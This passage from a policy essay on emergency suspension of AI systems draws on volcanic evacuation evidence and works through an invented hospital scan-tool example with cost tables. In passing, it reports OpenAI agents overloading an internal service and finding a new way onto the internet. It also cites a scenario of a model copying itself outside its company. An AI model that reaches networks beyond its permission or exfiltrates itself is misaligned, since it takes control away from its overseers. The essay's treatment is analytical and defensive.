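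These reports also don't warn the public. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Members of the public can submit reports through the website described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The plan therefore needs a separate rule for when officials must tell users.

### Who gives the order and what it says

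The best person to order a model stopped is probably a duty officer at the regulator, with a named deputy and the power to issue a short provisional order. A developer's on-call engineer can stop the model fastest, but works for the company that would lose money. A minister has more authority, but is harder to reach at 3 a.m. The duty officer also needs a second way of reaching people, because the evacuation order in Armero failed when the radio link went down.

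The order should be compulsory where the law allows, since more people leave when evacuation is mandatory than when it is only advised. Zhang and colleagues report that in early 2026 Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at government agencies and state-owned companies. Governments elsewhere could start with their own agencies. Other organisations might then follow, as households do when they see their neighbours leave.

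The plan should also name who inside the developer can stop a test. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can do this and who may approve a restart, and that it eventually wants systems to shut down automatically when severe problems occur. Automatic shutdown removes the temptation to wait, but it will also be triggered by false alarms that a person might have caught.

Some incidents require several companies and agencies to act together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how to coordinate with others when prevention fails. For example, the policies include no clear response for a model that copies itself outside the company but can't improve itself further.

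Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company could post a bond and forfeit it if the company failed to act when its own trigger was met.

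Losing the bond is the kind of cost that slows the race in Tan's model, because only the company that fails to act would pay it. But a company could protect its money by choosing a trigger that will never be met, so someone would have to check the triggers. Companies can also withdraw promises, though a bond would at least make that expensive. In February 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

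Mengesha's registry would show a hospital what its supplier intends to do, but not what ordinary users would do, because they don't file plans.

The first message to users should tell them what to do, by when, and which of their systems it concerns. Officials in the European exercises thought that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad warning or silence. Although these officials send warnings rather than receive them, their view is consistent with the experiments on recipients.

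### Who pays, what people use instead, and when service resumes

The regulator can leave the cost of a suspension with users, charge the developer, or pay from public funds. Most users can probably bear the cost for two days. A suspension lasting months is more like a long volcanic evacuation, in which people go back to protect their livelihoods. One compromise is to compensate firms that have lost most of their income, starting after a week, and recover the money from the developer if it was at fault. The payments should reward firms for not using the suspended system, unlike the Montserrat government's purchases of crops from the exclusion zone, which rewarded farmers for working there.

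People also need something to use while a system is suspended. The regulator could suspend only the dangerous function, as Google did in February 2024 when it paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people. If the whole system has to stop, users need a fallback, such as another tool or staff who can do the work by hand. Fallbacks cost money even in years without an incident, but Jackson (2026) gives a commercial reason to pay for them in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*: if damaging AI incidents become common, firms and countries that recover cheaply could overtake rivals that adopted AI sooner.

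Zhang and colleagues organise their proposal for China around the four phases of the country's emergency system: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They want the government to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit beforehand to a safety measure for each level of capability. These requirements cover only the first two phases, and they say they care more about "fire-resistant building codes" than about fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest suspending public access to dangerous models, but they don't discuss what the public would use instead. For recovery, they suggest rehearsing past incidents and investigating without blame so that staff speak honestly.

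The last decision is when to resume. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the internal service that its agents had overloaded, agents found a new way onto the internet. OpenAI had repaired the damage without removing the cause. After the Hugging Face breach, it resumed more cautiously, starting with smaller training runs while its largest stayed on hold.

A plan should require evidence that the cause of a suspension has gone before service resumes, and service should then return gradually. Users also need to know the conditions for resuming and the date of the next review, because people who see no end to an evacuation may go back of their own accord, as residents did at Tungurahua. Someone other than the official who ordered the suspension should approve its end, much as Guadeloupe's authorities turned to an outside panel.

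The table rates the evacuation evidence behind each decision and gives a sign that the regulator has chosen badly.

| Decision | Strength of the evacuation evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| What to monitor | Weak. Interviews around one volcano suggest that routine reports help. | Outsiders find incidents first, or reports fall while random checks find as many faults as before. |
| Which trigger | Weak to moderate. Officials hesitated in several crises without an agreed rule, but nobody has tested whether a rule would have helped. | Officials argue about the threshold during an incident, or raise it without naming a new safeguard. |
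| Who orders | Moderate that compulsory orders work better than advice, and weak on why officials delay. | The gap between trigger and order grows from one drill to the next. |
| First message | Fairly strong that people need an instruction, though mostly from experiments with imaginary disasters. | Many recipients ask whether the message applies to them. |
| Who pays | Fairly strong that livelihoods draw people back over months, and weak for suspensions of a few days. | Hospitals report full compliance while their staff use similar tools privately. |
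| What users do meanwhile | Moderate. Bad shelters added to the pressure to return at several volcanoes. | Switching to the fallback takes longer in each drill, or the drills stop. |
| When to resume | Weak, from a handful of volcanic crises. | Users go back without permission, or the fault returns. |

### A faulty update, hour by hour

In this invented example, 1,000 hospitals use the same AI tool to read scans. It runs on their own computers, so neither the developer nor the regulator can switch it off remotely. Each hospital reads ten scans an hour, day and night. The tool normally misses one tumour in every 2,000 scans.

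At midnight on Monday, the hospitals' computers install an update that makes the tool miss one more tumour in every 1,000 scans. Across all the hospitals, that is ten extra missed tumours an hour.

Specialists working for the regulator re-read one scan in ten. By 6 a.m., they have checked 6,000 scans since midnight and found nine missed tumours instead of the expected three. Nine in six hours triggers an alert. Chance alone would trigger one about six times a year, so staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. They find that eight of the nine were small lung tumours, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

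At 7 a.m., the duty officer orders hospitals to stop using the tool by noon and sends each one a list of its affected systems. Within an hour, 900 hospitals have opened the message. At the other 100, it sits in an inbox that nobody checks overnight.

**Noon.** Some hospitals have stopped. Others are ringing the developer, which is still investigating, or can't find enough staff to read scans by hand.

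**At midnight on Wednesday night,** the developer supplies a corrected version. Hospitals that never stopped install it immediately, and those that stopped resume in stages. On Thursday, 50 of the stopped hospitals use it while specialists re-read all 12,000 of their scans. The specialists should find about six missed tumours if the fault has gone, and about 18 if it hasn't. A result near six would allow the remaining hospitals to resume on Friday.

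If the regulator had relied on the developer to report the fault, a 72-hour deadline starting at 6 a.m. on Monday would have expired six hours after the correction arrived, and a 15-day deadline 12 days after it. The American laws would probably not cover this tool, because training a model to read scans is unlikely to have taken enough computing power to meet their threshold.

Now suppose each hospital had kept the previous version of the tool installed and practised switching to it. The table compares the two cases by the average share of hospitals that have stopped using the faulty version in each period. The figures are invented.

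| Period | Stopped, no fallback | Extra missed tumours | Stopped, with fallback | Extra missed tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, midnight to 7 a.m. | 0% | 70 | 0% | 70 |
| Monday, 7 a.m. to noon | 20% | 40 | 60% | 20 |
| Monday, noon to midnight | 40% | 72 | 80% | 24 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 60% | 192 | 90% | 48 |
| Total | | 374 | | 162 |

The fallback prevents 212 missed tumours and saves money during the incident. If reading scans by hand costs a hospital an extra $1,000 an hour, the suspension costs $34.6 million up to the end of Wednesday. If using the old version costs $200 an hour, the fallback costs $11.2 million, even though more hospitals stop. Keeping the old version ready might add $5 million a year. With one such incident a year, the fallback pays for itself. With one every ten years, it costs about $27 million more than it saves over the decade, or roughly $125,000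 for each missed tumour it prevents.

The result for patients depends almost entirely on the assumption that hospitals keep using the tool because they have no substitute. If they are instead waiting for the developer to confirm the fault, the fallback might not change how many stop, and 374 tumours would still go unnoticed. If the fallback raised the shares that stop only halfway, to 40%, 60% and 75%, 268 would. No study has measured this for hospitals. The example also assumes that the old version is as good as the new one was meant to be. If the old version missed about 0.4 more tumours per 1,000 scans than human readers do, the benefit would disappear.

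An earlier order prevents more harm if people have a fallback. If hospitals responded just as quickly, issuing the order at 6 a.m. would prevent nine missed tumours with the fallback and six without it.

### False confidence and what exercises can show

A detailed plan can make officials think they are ready when they have prepared only for the incident they imagined. Merapi's evacuation plan failed for that reason in 2010. AI incidents may be even harder to foresee. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can predict every way failures will combine. Officials who trust the plan may also stop looking for what it leaves out.

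The objection is a good reason not to write a separate script for every scenario. It applies less to deciding who may give an order or how to reach hospitals at night, because those decisions help in almost any incident. At Merapi, officials still saved many thousands of people after their plan failed. Mengesha recommends testing possible actions against hundreds of futures and choosing the actions that work in many of them. A fallback from another developer would do better in such a test than an old version of the same tool, which might share the fault.

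Table-top exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary crisis, can reveal some of what a plan lacks. The European exercises revealed missing triggers, and they showed that officials had no independent way to judge the model's risks and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. The officials also had to consider acting against a company that their own government had funded and promoted.

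Repeating an exercise helps to show whether a problem is peculiar to one group. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same AI crisis four times with a simulated US National Security Council. But repetition can't show how the public would behave, because the organisers or players have to imagine it. The players also don't lose money or face angry voters, so their decisions are closer to stated intentions than to real behaviour.

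A drill in which hospitals actually switch off a tool for an hour provides better evidence. The regulator can measure how many hospitals act, how long they take and whether doctors turn to something else. It could also randomly assign hospitals to receive the message with or without a deadline, and compare the results. Holding some drills at night and without notice would make them more realistic. An hour-long drill would still reveal little about a three-month suspension, during which money runs short and staff begin to doubt that the danger was real.
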